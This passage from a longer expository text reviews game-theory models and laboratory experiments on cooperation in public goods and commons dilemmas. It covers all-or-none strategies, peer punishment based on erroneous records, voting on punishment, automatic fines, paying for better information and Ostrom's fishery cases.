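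### The simpler all-or-none rule

When everyone is free riding, all-or-none players start contributing again without needing a lucky accident. Pinheiro, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2014) named the rule in *Evolution of All-or-None Strategies in Repeated Public Goods Dilemmas*, after it emerged in simulations with groups of two to ten players. The players could use any rule based on how many people had contributed in the last round, and they tended to copy whoever earned more.

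Hilbe, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues (2017), in *Memory-n strategies of direct reciprocity*, generalized it to longer memories. A player contributes only if, in each of the last k rounds, either everyone contributed or nobody did. A free ride therefore costs the group k rounds of cooperation. With perfectly patient players, the rule is an equilibrium if

k ≥ (gain from one free ride) / (loss from one round without cooperation) = (1 − r/n)/(r − 1)

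Three all-or-none players need only one round when the multiplier is 2, but three rounds when it is 1.2, so unlike friendly rivals, they have to know roughly what the public good is worth.

The rule is not defensible, because its players contribute once in every k + 1 rounds even alongside a permanent free rider. With three players, a multiplier of 2 and k = 1, the free rider averages 1.67 and the two all-or-none players 1.17. The free rider would have earned 2 by cooperating, so a player who cares only about their own payoff has no reason to free ride. But relative payoffs matter in a population where people imitate whoever earns most. When Pinheiro and colleagues matched all-or-none players against permanent free riders, all-or-none spread only after it had reached a critical share of the population.

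A larger k reduces the exploitation but makes slips more expensive. Zhang, Wu and Wang (2024), in *Adaptive coordination promotes collective cooperation in repeated social dilemmas*, derived the share of moves in which all-or-none players contribute:

e + (1 − 2e) × [(1 − e)ⁿ + eⁿ]ᵏ

With a slip rate of 1%, three players with k = 1 contribute 96% of the time, while ten players with k = 3 contribute only 73%. The players also have to use the same k. *Evolutionary dynamics under coordinated reciprocity* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that in two-player games, all-or-none players with different values of k fail to establish cooperation and sometimes hardly contribute.

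### When players disagree about what happened

All the proofs in this section, including those of the Nash equilibrium, the memory bound and the equilibrium condition for all-or-none, cover only implementation errors. Murase and Baek remark that their n-player strategy can also correct perception errors if these are rare enough. The players' disagreement disappears once everyone is free riding, and they can then wait for the slips that restore cooperation.

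That wait can be extremely long. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara all contribute in round 1, but Ben thinks Ann kept her token. No other error occurs. The table compares the 256 successful strategies, which all lead to the same moves here, with all-or-none at k = 1.

| Round | Successful strategies: Ann, Ben, Cara | All-or-none: Ann, Ben, Cara |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | all contribute | all contribute |
| 2 | contributes, keeps, contributes | contributes, keeps, contributes |
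| 3 | all keep | all keep |
| 4 | all keep | all contribute |
| 5 | all keep | all contribute |

Under the successful strategies, Ben keeps his token in round 2 to punish Ann. If Ann really had free ridden, Cara would have punished her too, and Ben would have gone back to contributing in round 3. But Cara saw no free riding, so she didn't punish Ann. None of the rules for contributing covers the history Ben now sees, so he keeps his token again, while Ann and Cara punish him for round 2. They would still forgive him if he contributed alone in round 4, as a player who had kept the token by mistake twice would do. Ben doesn't contribute, because he believes Ann free rode first.

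From then on, nobody contributes until further slips coincide. Three CAPRI players are in the same position from round 7. To recover, two of them must contribute by mistake in the same round, which has a probability of about 3e², where e is the chance of a slip on each move. At the rate Murase and Baek used in their tests, one slip in 10,000 moves, this takes about 33 million rounds on average. Misreadings would have to be rarer than that for the group to spend most of its time cooperating. Fewer slips make the wait longer, so these strategies work badly for a group that rarely slips but sometimes misreads.

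All-or-none players recover by round 4 because they ignore who defected first and need only one round in which everyone makes the same move and everyone sees it. This leniency helps them recover from a misunderstanding, but it also lets a permanent free rider exploit them. Recovery becomes less reliable in larger groups because each player has to read all the others correctly. Ten players make 90 such readings per round, and if each reading is wrong 1% of the time, all 90 are correct in only 40% of rounds.

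Players may also mistake a free ride for a contribution, which weakens deterrence instead of setting off retaliation. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (2025) gives a condition for cooperation under such mistakes in a different setting, where people choose whether to help one person at a time and others judge them by what they did. Without costly punishment, cooperation can be stable only if the probability of recognizing a refusal to help, multiplied by the benefit of help, exceeds the cost of helping. If the benefit is 1.5 times the cost, people must recognize more than two thirds of refusals.

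Defensibility is also in doubt. *Unbeatable imitation of a friend* (2025) points out that tit-for-tat keeps two players' long-run payoffs equal when both see every move, but generally not when they can misread each other's moves. It conjectures that the unbeatable strategies it studies may also become beatable.

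## Punishing on the basis of false records

In the strategies described so far, players punish a free rider by withholding contributions or overfishing, which also hurts everyone who behaved well. Players who can see who did what can instead use peer punishment, giving up some of their own earnings to reduce those of one particular player.

Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, tested punishment when players had accurate information. Groups of four played a public goods game for ten rounds, and each player received 20 tokens per round. Every token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to each member. In one version, players then saw what each of the others had contributed and could buy punishment points. Each point took away 10% of the target's earnings for that round. One point cost the buyer 1 token, and ten points cost 30. Everyone knew which round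 was the last, so players who cared only about their own earnings should not have contributed or punished.

Fixed groups contributed 7.5 tokens on average without punishment and 17.0 with it. By the last round, the averages were 3.2 and 18.2. Punishment raised contributions from 3.7 to 11.5 even when the experimenters reshuffled the groups every round. In that case, punishers had little to gain from changing anyone's behavior. Most of the punishment went to people who gave less than the others.

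Higher contributions do not guarantee higher earnings, because punishment takes tokens from both the punisher and the target. *Why punishment is worth it in the end* (Yong, 2008) describes an experiment by Gächter, Renner and Sefton in which 207 people played in fixed groups of three for either 10 or 50 rounds. Each token spent on punishment took three from the target. In the 10-round games, players who could punish earned 4.7 tokens less per round than players who could not. In the 50-round games they earned about 3 more, because contributions stayed high with little further punishment. The threat of punishment was enough to sustain contributions as long as everyone could see who had contributed.

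### A record with errors

Ambrus and Greiner (2012), in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, ran a similar 50-round game in which the record was sometimes false. The participants were 339 students at the University of New South Wales, who played in fixed groups of three. In each round, a player had 20 tokens and either contributed them all or kept them all. A contribution paid 10 tokens to each of the three members, so it cost the contributor a net 10 and gained the group a net 10. Each player earned 30 if everyone contributed and 20 if nobody did.

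About half of the groups saw one another's true choices. The others saw a public record in which every contribution had a 10% chance of appearing as "no contribution". A player who kept the tokens never appeared as a contributor. The participants knew how the errors arose. Their earnings depended on their true choices, but they learned those earnings only at the end, so they couldn't use them to check the record.

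Ambrus and Greiner combined both kinds of record with three punishment conditions:

- None.
- Ordinary: each point cost the punisher 1 token and the target 3. The target could not lose more than that round's earnings from the game.
- Strong: each point cost the punisher 1 token and the target 6, with no limit, so a player could end a round with a loss.

The averages, in tokens per player per round, were as follows.

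| Punishment | Contribution, true record | Contribution, noisy record | Net earnings, true record | Net earnings, noisy record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.59 | 4.04 | 22.80 | 22.02 |
| Ordinary | 12.40 | 9.60 | 23.66 | 19.10 |
| Strong | 17.61 | 16.04 | 25.45 | 23.48 |

Earnings rose with the severity of punishment when the record was true, but when it was noisy they fell under ordinary punishment and recovered under strong punishment. Players with ordinary punishment and a noisy record earned 19.10, less than the 20 they would have had if nobody had ever contributed or punished.

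Ordinary punishment raised contributions under noise, which by itself would have increased earnings from 22.02 to 24.80. But players received an average of 1.45 punishment points per round, compared with 0.64 when the record was true. Each point took 1 token from the punisher and up to 3 from the target, so punishment used up 5.7 tokens per player per round. Strong punishment used up 4.5 tokens, but it raised contributions so much more that players earned about as much as they would have without punishment.

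Punishment stays expensive under noise because false records keep creating apparent offences. Even if all three members contribute in every round, at least one of them is recorded as not contributing in 27% of rounds. When records were accurate, groups that started and finished with full contributions never punished anyone. When records were noisy, no group under ordinary punishment both started and finished with full contributions. Some groups under strong punishment did, but they kept punishing a little throughout the game.

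Records of "no contribution" also become less informative as cooperation improves. Players under ordinary punishment contributed 48% of the time, and about 8% of their "no contribution" records were false. Under strong punishment they contributed 80% of the time, and about 29% of those records were false. If everybody always contributed, every such record would be false. The salmon fleets in the Baltic model have the same difficulty, because they must respond to an alarm they know is false.

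If a colleague has paid for thirty cups in a row, the rest of the office will probably assume that one missing tick is a mistake. Ambrus and Greiner's participants could not use a member's history in this way, because the screen listed the other two members anonymously and in a new random order each round. Groups that can follow each member's history might therefore do better with the same error rate.

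### How firm the U shape is

Members of a group influence one another, so a cautious test of these differences treats each group as a single observation, which leaves 18 to 20 observations per condition. On this test, earnings under noise are statistically significantly higher with strong punishment than with ordinary punishment (p = 0.033), meaning that chance alone would rarely produce so clear a difference.

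The fall in earnings from no punishment to ordinary punishment is not significant on the same group-level test (p = 0.319). Ambrus and Greiner also ran a regression on all 16,950 individual decisions, allowing for the similarity of decisions within a group, and estimated a fall of 2.9 tokens, significant at the 5% level. The abstract's statement that ordinary punishment significantly lowers earnings therefore relies on the regression. The results may differ because the test uses only the ranking of the groups, while the regression uses the size of their earnings. A few groups with very low earnings due to punishment could pull down the average without changing the ranking much.

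There is better evidence that noise makes ordinary punishment more harmful. Under ordinary punishment, earnings fell from 23.66 with a true record to 19.10 with a noisy one, which is significant at the group level (p = 0.024). The fall under strong punishment is only weakly significant (p = 0.069). Without punishment, noise made no measurable difference to earnings, which suggests that it lowers earnings through punishment. However, groups without punishment contributed so little that there was little cooperation for noise to reduce.

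In Ambrus and Greiner's experiment, ordinary punishment lowered earnings when the record was noisy. Even with a true record, it raised them by only 0.86 tokens, which is not statistically significant, whereas Gächter, Renner and Sefton found a gain of about 3 tokens. One difference is that players in the earlier experiment could contribute any number of tokens, while Ambrus and Greiner's players had to contribute all or none.

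A longer game would probably not have helped. The comparisons give much the same results over just the last 30 or 20 rounds, and contributions under ordinary punishment with a noisy record were falling in the second half of the game.

### How people react to undeserved punishment

With ordinary punishment and a true record, each punishment point that a free rider received raised the chance of a contribution in the next round by about 4 percentage points. Each point that a contributor received lowered that chance by about 10 percentage points. False records expose more contributors to punishment, because players assigned more than five times as many points to a record of "no contribution" as to a record of a contribution. Under strong punishment, contributors were less likely to stop contributing after being punished, but they lost more from each mistake.

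Contributors made some allowance for errors. Punishment discouraged those with a false record only about a third as much as those with a correct one, probably because they could see the false record themselves and understood why the others had punished them. A contributor punished despite a correct record has no such explanation and may put it down to spite or to revenge for an earlier round. *Individual, Dictator, and Democratic punishment in public good games* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2019) reports that groups can reduce punishment of that kind by voting on whom to punish.

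Ambrus and Greiner's estimates in the 2012 paper do not support the idea that noise makes punishment less effective at reforming real free riders. A punishment point's effect on a free rider's next move was less than one percentage point smaller under noise, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and their discussion of the results concludes that noise does not seem to matter here. Their introduction gives such an effect as a second reason why punishment works less well under noise, since a free rider might see little point in contributing if a false record could bring punishment anyway.

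The size of the penalties helps to explain why strong punishment worked better. Under ordinary punishment with a noisy record, a free rider lost about 6.7 tokens per round to punishment and a contributor lost about 1.8, including losses due to false records. Free riders therefore lost 4.9 more tokens to punishment than contributors did, but saved 10 by not contributing. Under strong punishment the difference was 7.6 tokens, much closer to the 10 saved. These averages include groups in which cooperation had already collapsed, so the difference may have been larger in groups that still cooperated.

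### When each player sees something different

Ambrus and Greiner's players all saw the same false record. In *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt*, Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni (2010) studied perception errors instead, and varied how often they occurred. Students in Bonn played ten rounds in fixed groups of four, with the same endowment and returns as in Fehr and Gächter's experiment. Each player received a separate report of each other player's contribution. Depending on the treatment, a report was correct 100%, 90% or 50% of the time, and a false report showed a random number of tokens. One player might therefore be told that Ann had given 20 tokens while another was told that she had given 3. Each token spent on punishment took three from the target.

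The last two columns of the table give the share of the possible gains that the groups achieved. A group scores 0% if nobody contributes or punishes, and 100% if everyone contributes everything and nobody punishes.

| Correct reports | Punishment | Contribution | Points per opportunity to punish | Gains, rounds 1–5 | Gains, rounds 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | yes | 16.8 | 0.28 | 42% | 69% |
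| 90% | yes | 16.4 | 0.36 | 48% | 44% |
| 50% | yes | 11.3 | 0.46 | 12% | 8% |
| 100% | no | 9.2 | – | 55% | 37% |
| 50% | no | 8.8 | – | 54% | 34% |

Grechenig and colleagues found that players punished more when the evidence was poor. The researchers had expected less punishment, in keeping with the legal maxim that it is better to let ten guilty people go than to make one innocent person suffer. When reports were 50% accurate, players punished on 25% of occasions, compared with 13% when all reports were correct. Their punishments were milder, averaging 1.84 points instead of 2.20.

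Players seem to have punished more when the records were less accurate mainly because more people looked like free riders. The amount of punishment no longer differs significantly between the treatments once the analysis accounts for how each reported contribution compared with the punisher's own. At 50% accuracy, players also became less discriminating, punishing more people whose reported contribution was close to theirs.

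At that error rate, groups did significantly worse with punishment than without it, although any player could have chosen not to punish. At 90% accuracy the harm was less obvious. Contributions were almost as high as with perfect information, but the gains did not grow over time, and in the second half of the game they were not significantly different from those of groups that could not punish.

Each group produces 12 reports per round. At 90% accuracy, there is a 72% chance that at least one player sees an apparent shortfall even when everyone contributes everything. As in Ambrus and Greiner's experiment, players can keep contributions high, but they never stop needing to punish.

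Low and high contributors again reacted to punishment in opposite ways. For each punishment point received, people who had contributed less than the group's average raised their next contribution by 0.72 tokens, and people who had contributed the average or more lowered theirs by 0.47. Neither reaction changed significantly with the accuracy of the reports, so there is no clear sign that contributors made allowances for the chance that a punisher had seen a false report.

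This differs from Ambrus and Greiner's finding, perhaps because nobody in Bonn could see what the punisher had seen, so a victim could not tell a misreading from malice. The evidence for this explanation is thin, because it comes from comparing two quite different experiments. Grechenig and colleagues also had only 12 groups per treatment. Their estimate for contributors at 50% accuracy points to a milder reaction, but it is too imprecise to rely on.

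Deliberate punishment of contributors is rare among students in Bonn, so most of the misdirected punishment there probably came from false reports. By contrast, *Antisocial punishment across societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports public goods experiments with 16 groups of participants around the world, some of which punished high contributors as much as low ones. In some places this cancelled the benefit of punishment for cooperation, even though nobody had false information.

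### When nobody knows what the others could afford

A correct record of contributions can still mislead, because someone who gave little may have had little to give. In *Punishment, Cooperation, and Cheater Detection in “Noisy” Social Exchange*, Bornstein and Weisel (2010) gave players a new random endowment each round. When everyone could see the endowments, punishment raised cooperation to the level usual in other experiments. When players knew only their own endowment, they spent about 60% as much on punishment, and it had what Bornstein and Weisel call an arguably negligible effect on cooperation.

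Patel, Cartwright and van Vugt (2010), in *Punishment Cannot Sustain Cooperation in a Public Good Game with Free-Rider Anonymity*, studied a game in which free riders could pass for people with a legitimate reason not to contribute. Punishment fell, and the group could not sustain cooperation. Doubt thus made these players more reluctant to punish, but Grechenig and colleagues found that false reports made people punish more. The false reports in Grechenig's experiment made more people look like offenders, whereas a hidden endowment doesn't change the contributions and gives low contributors a possible excuse.

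Groups can adapt to hidden endowments if these stay the same from round to round. De Geest and Kingsley, in *Norm Enforcement with Incomplete Information*, gave two members of each group 30 tokens and the other two 10, and let everyone see contributions but not endowments. The players settled on 10 tokens as the least that anyone should give. They punished players who gave nothing as severely as if those players were rich, and generally spared those who gave 10. Cooperation was stable but lower than when endowments were visible, because rich players could pass as poor by giving 10.

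This solution works because a poor player can always avoid suspicion by giving 10. But Ambrus and Greiner's contributors could do nothing to prevent a false record.

### From contributions to harvests

In these experiments on false records and hidden endowments, people could give to a common fund, whereas fishers take from a common stock. Ramalingam, Morales and Walker (2018), in *Peer Punishment in Repeated Isomorphic Give and Take Social Dilemmas*, tested whether this difference changes the effect of punishment when everyone has accurate information. Groups of four played either a giving game or a taking game with identical payoffs, like the Provision and Maintenance games described earlier. They played ten rounds without punishment, then twenty more in which members of some groups could punish each other.

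Punishment raised overall earnings in the taking game but not in the giving game. In the taking game, more players joined in punishing those who left the least in the shared account. Accurate records may therefore be more valuable in a fishery than the contribution experiments suggest. But if people are more willing to punish taking, a crew falsely recorded as overfishing might also face more punishers. Ramalingam and colleagues did not include false records, so their experiment did not test this.

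Their game, like other token games, has no changing stock. They cite an experiment by Cason and Gangadharan (2015) in which punishment increased cooperation less when payoffs were not linear in contributions or harvests. One of the experiment's games was a common-pool resource game. Cason and Gangadharan attribute the weaker effect to the greater complexity of the decision.

Fishery records can also make a free rider look honest, the opposite of the error Ambrus and Greiner studied. A crew that lands part of its catch in secret gets a clean record and escapes punishment, while honest crews may still be punished because of clerical errors. Grechenig and colleagues' random reports included both kinds of mistake, but their players could not falsify a report.

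Mistaken punishment could also have more lasting effects in a fishery. If a contributor reacts by keeping 20 tokens, the others lose 10 tokens each, but everyone gets a new endowment in the next round. If a crew reacts by taking more fish, fewer are left to breed, so a single false record can reduce catches for several seasons.

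## Voting, central enforcement and better information as remedies for mistaken punishment

A group could guard against mistaken punishment by requiring several members to agree on a target, so that one member's misreading is not enough to get someone punished. Two experiments tested this idea, with opposite results.

### What voting should achieve

In *Consensual punishment does not promote cooperation in the six-person prisoner's dilemma game*, Van Miltenburg, Przepiorka and Buskens (2017) had 252 participants in Utrecht play in groups of six, and the computer formed new groups after every round. Each player had 20 points and contributed either all of them or none. Each contribution gave 8 points to every group member, including the contributor, so a player earned 12 points more by not contributing.

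The players then saw one another's moves and chose whom to punish. Each punisher gave up 2 points to deduct 6 from the target. Under the individual rule, every such choice took effect. The other two rules required at least two and at least three players, respectively, to pick the same target. Otherwise, neither the punishers nor the target lost points.

In half of the sessions the players also made perception errors. They knew that each observer had a 20% chance of seeing any given move reversed, independently of the other observers.

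Suppose that three of the five observers are willing to punish anyone who looks like a free rider. Under the two-vote rule, a real free rider loses 12 points if exactly two of the three see the free riding correctly (a 38.4% chance) and 18 points if all three do (a 51.2% chance), so the expected loss is 13.82 points. The table gives the same calculation for the other cases.

| Votes needed | Free rider expects to lose | Contributor expects to lose | Difference | Free rider escapes | Contributor is punished |
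|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.40 | 3.60 | 10.8 | 0.8% | 48.8% |
| 2 | 13.82 | 1.30 | 12.5 | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| 3 | 9.22 | 0.14 | 9.1 | 48.8% | 0.8% |

The two-vote rule punishes most free riders but spares most contributors. It is the only one of the three rules that deters free riding here, because the expected punishment for free riding has to exceed that for contributing by more than the 12 points a free rider gains. All three rules would deter free riding if four players were willing to punish, and none would if only two were. Van Miltenburg and colleagues therefore predicted that the two-vote rule would produce the most cooperation when players misread each other.

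### What happened in Utrecht

The participants played 15 rounds without punishment and then 15 under one of the rules. The table shows how much each rule changed the probability of contributing, in percentage points, and earnings per round, in points.

| Votes needed | Cooperation, accurate view | Cooperation, misreading | Earnings, accurate view | Earnings, misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +42 | +30 | +2.9 | −1.7 |
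| 2 | +71 | −3 | +12.6 | −2.6 |
| 3 | +77 | +4 | +16.9 | −1.3 |

Voting worked better than individual punishment when players had an accurate view. With misreading, neither voting rule changed cooperation by a statistically significant amount, while individual punishment still raised it but used up more than the extra contributions were worth. All three rules then left players significantly worse off than without punishment.

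The calculation assumed that the number of willing punishers would stay the same. Van Miltenburg and colleagues expected it to rise with the number of votes required, because each voter would run less risk of hurting a contributor. Instead, players who might be misreading others' contributions were 29 percentage points less likely to act against an apparent free rider under the two-vote rule than under the individual rule. They were 20 points less likely under the three-vote rule, but that difference was not statistically significant.

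The reported differences imply that, when players might be misreading others' behavior, they punished at most about 51% of apparent free riders under the individual rule. They voted to punish at most 22% under the two-vote rule and 31% under the three-vote rule. If five observers act independently at those rates, a real free rider would lose an average of about 12 points under the individual rule, 3 under the two-vote rule and 2 under the three-vote rule. Free riding was profitable under all three rules, but far more clearly under the voting rules.

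The reason people voted so rarely is less clear. A failed vote cost nothing, but nobody else learned of it, so a player who voted alone saw no sign that others might join in next time. Low cooperation may also have reduced the number of votes, if free riders are less willing to punish free riding.

Each combination of rule and accuracy was tested in only two sessions of 18 or 24 people, who kept meeting one another in new groups. The main results hold in an analysis that allows for this, but the small difference in cooperation between the two voting rules under misreading does not.

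### A vote that did help

Ambrus and Greiner also tested voting in their 2019 study. Their 480 participants in Sydney played 20 rounds in fixed groups of five. Each player had 50 points and contributed all or none, and each contribution gave every member 15 points. A player therefore gained 35 points by free riding, but everyone earned 75 if all contributed and 50 if nobody did. In the noisy version, as in the 2012 experiment, a contribution had a 10% chance of appearing on the public record as "no contribution".

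Under individual punishment, a player paid 5 points to take 15 from someone else. Under majority voting, a member who received at least three of the four possible votes lost 60 points, and each of the other four paid 5, regardless of how they had voted. In a third version, the computer picked one of those four at random and applied that member's decision for all four.

| Who decides | Contribution, true record | Contribution, noisy record | Earnings, true record | Earnings, noisy record |
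|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each member alone | 23.3 | 18.8 | 53.7 | 50.9 |
| Majority vote | 36.8 | 27.6 | 65.2 | 58.0 |
| One random member | 27.6 | 21.0 | 49.6 | 45.9 |

False records lowered earnings by 7 points in groups that voted. But even with a noisy record, they earned significantly more than groups with individual punishment (p = 0.003). The evidence that they contributed more is weaker (p = 0.055).

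Ambrus and Greiner ran no version without punishment, so they could not test directly whether a group with a noisy record should punish. A group unable to punish would have to contribute about 16 of its 50 points, or 32%, to earn 58.0 points. In their 2012 experiment, groups with a noisy record and no punishment contributed only 20% of their tokens, so voting was probably better than no punishment.

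### Why the two experiments disagree

When the record was noisy, players in Sydney were more likely to vote against an apparent free rider than to punish one on their own, while players in Utrecht were less likely to. Van Miltenburg and colleagues, who knew the Sydney results from a 2015 working paper, list five differences in design that might explain this contrast.

| | Utrecht | Sydney |
|---|---|---|
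| Groups | six people, new every round | five people, fixed |
| Error rate | 20% | 10% |
| Direction of errors | both | only contributions look like free riding |
| Who sees the error | each observer separately | everyone |
| Who pays for a successful vote | those who voted for it | all other members |

The type of group and the division of costs cannot be the whole explanation, because both were the same in the Utrecht sessions without errors, where voting raised cooperation by more than 70 percentage points. Fixed groups may still help when there are errors. Each member in Sydney kept the same number throughout, so the others could see if somebody with one bad record had contributed in every earlier round. Players in Utrecht could not build up such a history.

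The other three differences determine how often willing voters can agree. Suppose three people will vote against anyone they see free riding, and all three votes are needed. In Utrecht, all three would recognize a real free rider only 51% of the time. Halving the 20% error rate would raise this to 73%, while keeping that rate but showing everyone the same record would raise it to 80%. If free riders never appeared as contributors, as in Sydney, it would rise to 100%. The shared record and the one-way errors are therefore the most likely reasons voting worked in Sydney.

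A shared record also prevents voting from correcting mistakes. If the record wrongly lists Ann as a free rider, all four of the others see the same mistake, and counting their votes cannot correct it. A vote can filter out individual misreadings, but those occurred only in Utrecht, where voting failed.

In Sydney, voting helped mainly by stopping spiteful punishment. When the record was noisy, correctly recorded contributors lost 2.1 points per round under individual punishment but only 0.2 under voting, because people who wanted to retaliate against a contributor almost never won a majority. Across all contributors, including those with a false record, the average loss was 3.4 points under individual punishment and 2.0 under voting. Free riders lost about the same under both rules (8.4 and 8.6).

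Two earlier experiments that did not introduce errors fit this explanation. As van Miltenburg and colleagues recount, Casari and Luini (2009) found that requiring two punishers raised cooperation and earnings where players often punished contributors. A 2014 study by van Miltenburg and others found that it lowered both where players seldom punished contributors. There, the votes mostly blocked deserved punishment of free riders.

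The size of the penalty probably mattered too, though it is not among the five differences. In Sydney, a successful vote took 60 points from someone who had gained 35 by free riding. In Utrecht, two votes took 12 points from someone who had gained 12, so a free rider who was caught every time would only have broken even.

### One punisher instead of many

A group can also give one person the power to punish. In the Sydney experiment, this was the worst of the three arrangements. The randomly chosen member could punish a contributor without anyone else's agreement, and players tended to choose punishment more often when they might be deciding for the whole group. Contributors lost nearly twice as much on average as under individual punishment.

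The chosen member was also a player and might have had grievances against the others. Fischer, Grechenig and Meier (2016), in *Monopolizing Sanctioning Power under Noise Eliminates Perverse Punishment*, tested giving the power to an outsider instead. Each of their groups in Bonn had four contributors and a fifth person who shared in the public good but could not contribute. In one version only the fifth person could punish, and in the other only the four contributors could. The groups stayed together for 30 rounds, and everyone received the same report of each contribution, which was correct 100%, 75% or 50% of the time.

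Peers sometimes singled out above-average contributors for punishment, but the outsiders did not. Fischer and colleagues suggest that peers do this partly because they are contributors themselves and may, for instance, resent being made to look bad or want revenge for an earlier round.

Even so, the groups did no better overall. At 100% and 50% accuracy, the two versions did not differ significantly in contributions, punishment or earnings. At 75%, peers punished much more in the early rounds and kept contributions higher in the later ones, but the cost of punishing cancelled the benefit. Noise lowered contributions in both versions. With only eight groups in each condition, the experiment could have been too small to detect moderate differences, but it gives no reason to expect one well-meaning punisher with poor information to do better than four.

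### Fines that follow automatically

A court or an agency can remove all discretion by fining everyone recorded as a free rider. The remaining question is how much error such a system can tolerate.

In *Judicial Error and Cooperation*, Markussen, Putterman and Tyran (2014) tested this with 390 economics students in Copenhagen. Each member of a group of five had 20 points, and each point contributed paid 0.3 to every member, so keeping a point earned its owner 0.7 more than contributing it. The computer charged a fine of either 0.8 or 0.6 for each point kept, so contributing was more profitable only under the higher fine.

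Two kinds of error could occur. In one condition, the computer sometimes charged the full fine of a complete free rider whatever the player had done. In the other, it sometimes charged nothing whatever the player had done. If either error happens with probability p, a player's own choice affects the fine only in the remaining cases, so the expected fine for keeping a point falls to

(1 − p) × fine

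A fine of 0.8 therefore deters free riding only if the error rate p is at most 12.5%. At 25%, the lower of the two error rates in the experiment, the expected fine is 0.6, which is too small to deter free riding.

Without errors, the higher fine raised contributions from 24% to 86% of the endowment. Both kinds of error lowered contributions by similar amounts, as the formula implies. Contributions fell more at an error rate of 50% than at 25%, and more when the errors turned a sufficient fine into an insufficient one. Errors also lowered contributions when the fine was already insufficient without them, which suggests that people respond to the size of a penalty even when free riding still pays.

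Fining contributors directly wastes money, unlike letting free riders off. With the higher fine and an error rate of 25%, the expected difference in earnings is 0.25 × 0.8 × 20 = 4 points per player. The students would pay more to prevent wrongful fines than wrongful escapes, but only by about as much as this difference justified. They did regard wrongful fines as less fair. In a questionnaire, 58% thought that most people would call it unfair or very unfair to fine a full contributor, compared with 45% for letting a free rider off.

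The two errors may have unequal effects when a person decides whom to punish. Markussen and colleagues describe an experiment by Dickson, Gordon and Huber (2009) in which one participant had this role. Contributions fell faster when innocent participants were sometimes reported as guilty than when guilty ones were sometimes reported as innocent, because the enforcer punished less often for fear of a mistake.

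### Which system people choose

Markussen, Putterman and Wang (2017), in *Governing Collective Action in the Face of Observational Error*, let groups of five in Hangzhou choose between automatic fines and peer punishment. Each player contributed all or none of 20 points and gained 12 by free riding. If a group chose automatic fines, everyone paid a fee of 3 points per round, and anyone recorded as a free rider lost 16. In some versions, the record showed the opposite of a player's move 10% of the time. Free riding then increased a player's expected fine by 16 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 12.8 points, only just enough to outweigh the 12-point gain and deter it.

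After trying both systems, the groups voted four times on which to use next. When both systems had accurate records, about half of the votes were for fines. Errors in the peers' record alone raised this to more than 90%, and errors in the authority's record alone lowered it to about 30%. When both records had errors, it was about 70%. The rise from half to 70% fits the idea that errors put voters off peer punishment more than fines, but with only 11 or 12 groups in each version, it is not statistically significant overall.

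Groups preferred fines partly because errors reduced average earnings by about 12% under fines, compared with about 20% under peer punishment. Wrongful fines alone would have reduced earnings by only 4% if everyone had kept contributing, so the errors must also have reduced contributions. Groups still leaned towards fines when the analysis controlled for their earlier earnings. Markussen and colleagues suggest that people dislike punishing someone who may be innocent, and resent a wrongful penalty more when it comes from a fellow member than from an impersonal system. They did not measure either feeling directly.

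In *Information-sensitive Leviathans*, Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni (2016) let players move between systems individually instead of voting as a group. Players mostly preferred to punish each other themselves when they could see contributions clearly, and central punishment became more popular when they could not. The central authority was a participant who decided whom to punish, so the preference for central enforcement under poor information does not seem to depend on automatic fines.

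### Paying to find out

In all of these arrangements, the quality of the record is fixed. In *Self-governance in noisy social dilemmas*, Nicklisch, Putterman and Thöni (2017) let people pay to improve it. Their 240 participants in Hamburg played 20 rounds in fixed groups of four, with 22 tokens each per round. The reports each player received about the others' contributions were correct 50% of the time. Before each round, the player could raise this to 75% with one payment or to 100% with two. Each payment was 0.2 tokens in some groups and 1 token in others.

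Players bought either perfect information or none in 95% of cases. They made an average of 1.1 of the two possible payments at the low price and about 0.5 at the high price. Contributions averaged 15.0 out of 20 tokens at the low price and 11.0 at the high price, a significant difference.

In the Hamburg experiment, players who had paid for information punished somebody in 45% of rounds, compared with 14% for those who had not. Players chose whether to pay, so some of the difference may arise because people who already want to punish are more likely to buy information. People in Grechenig and colleagues' experiment punished freely on reports that were wrong half of the time, but they had no way to check those reports. The Hamburg results suggest that many people prefer to check when they can.

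In half of the groups, everyone could see who had paid for information before deciding how much to contribute. Players in these groups contributed more when others had bought more information, presumably because they took it as a warning. But making the payments public did not raise contributions on average. It can also show players that nobody is checking, which gives them less to fear from free riding. At the high price, the groups with public payments bought the least information and contributed only 9.4 tokens.

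Spending on punishment halved from the first ten rounds to the second ten, while spending on information fell by only 27%. The groups needed fewer penalties once contributions were stable, but they kept checking. A perfect view cost 0.4 tokens, much less than punishing on the basis of false reports.

Better records cannot help if the effect of punishment is unpredictable. In *The cost of noise* (2022), Salahshour, Oberhauser and Smerlak made this effect random. Contributions fell as the randomness grew. People punished others more, including those who had contributed, and the gains from the game were 45% lower than without noise.

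### Cheap checks and graduated sanctions in real commons

Some fishers get accurate information with little effort. Markussen, Putterman and Wang cite the case of Alanya in Turkey from Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990). About 100 local fishers divided the water into fishing spots and assigned each to one boat. A boat that strayed into another's spot was likely to meet the fisher assigned there, who had the strongest reason to object. Self-regulation failed in the bay of Izmir, which had 1,800 fishers and no such system. The two fisheries differed in other ways, but a rule that makes violations easy to see reduces both false accusations and undetected cheating.

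Inspection also needs a sensible rule to enforce. In *Punishment and inspection for governing the commons in a feedback-evolving game*, Chen and Szolnoki (2018) model a renewable resource that shrinks and recovers depending on how much people take. In their model, even harsh punishment of those who take too much cannot save the resource if the people who follow the rules take more than it can regrow.

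Ostrom found that communities with long-lasting commons usually impose graduated sanctions, with a small penalty for a first offence and larger ones for serious or repeated offences. She argued that a heavy fine can make someone in unusual difficulty resentful and less willing to follow the rules later. The experiments on false records suggest the same danger, since contributors often gave less after others punished them.

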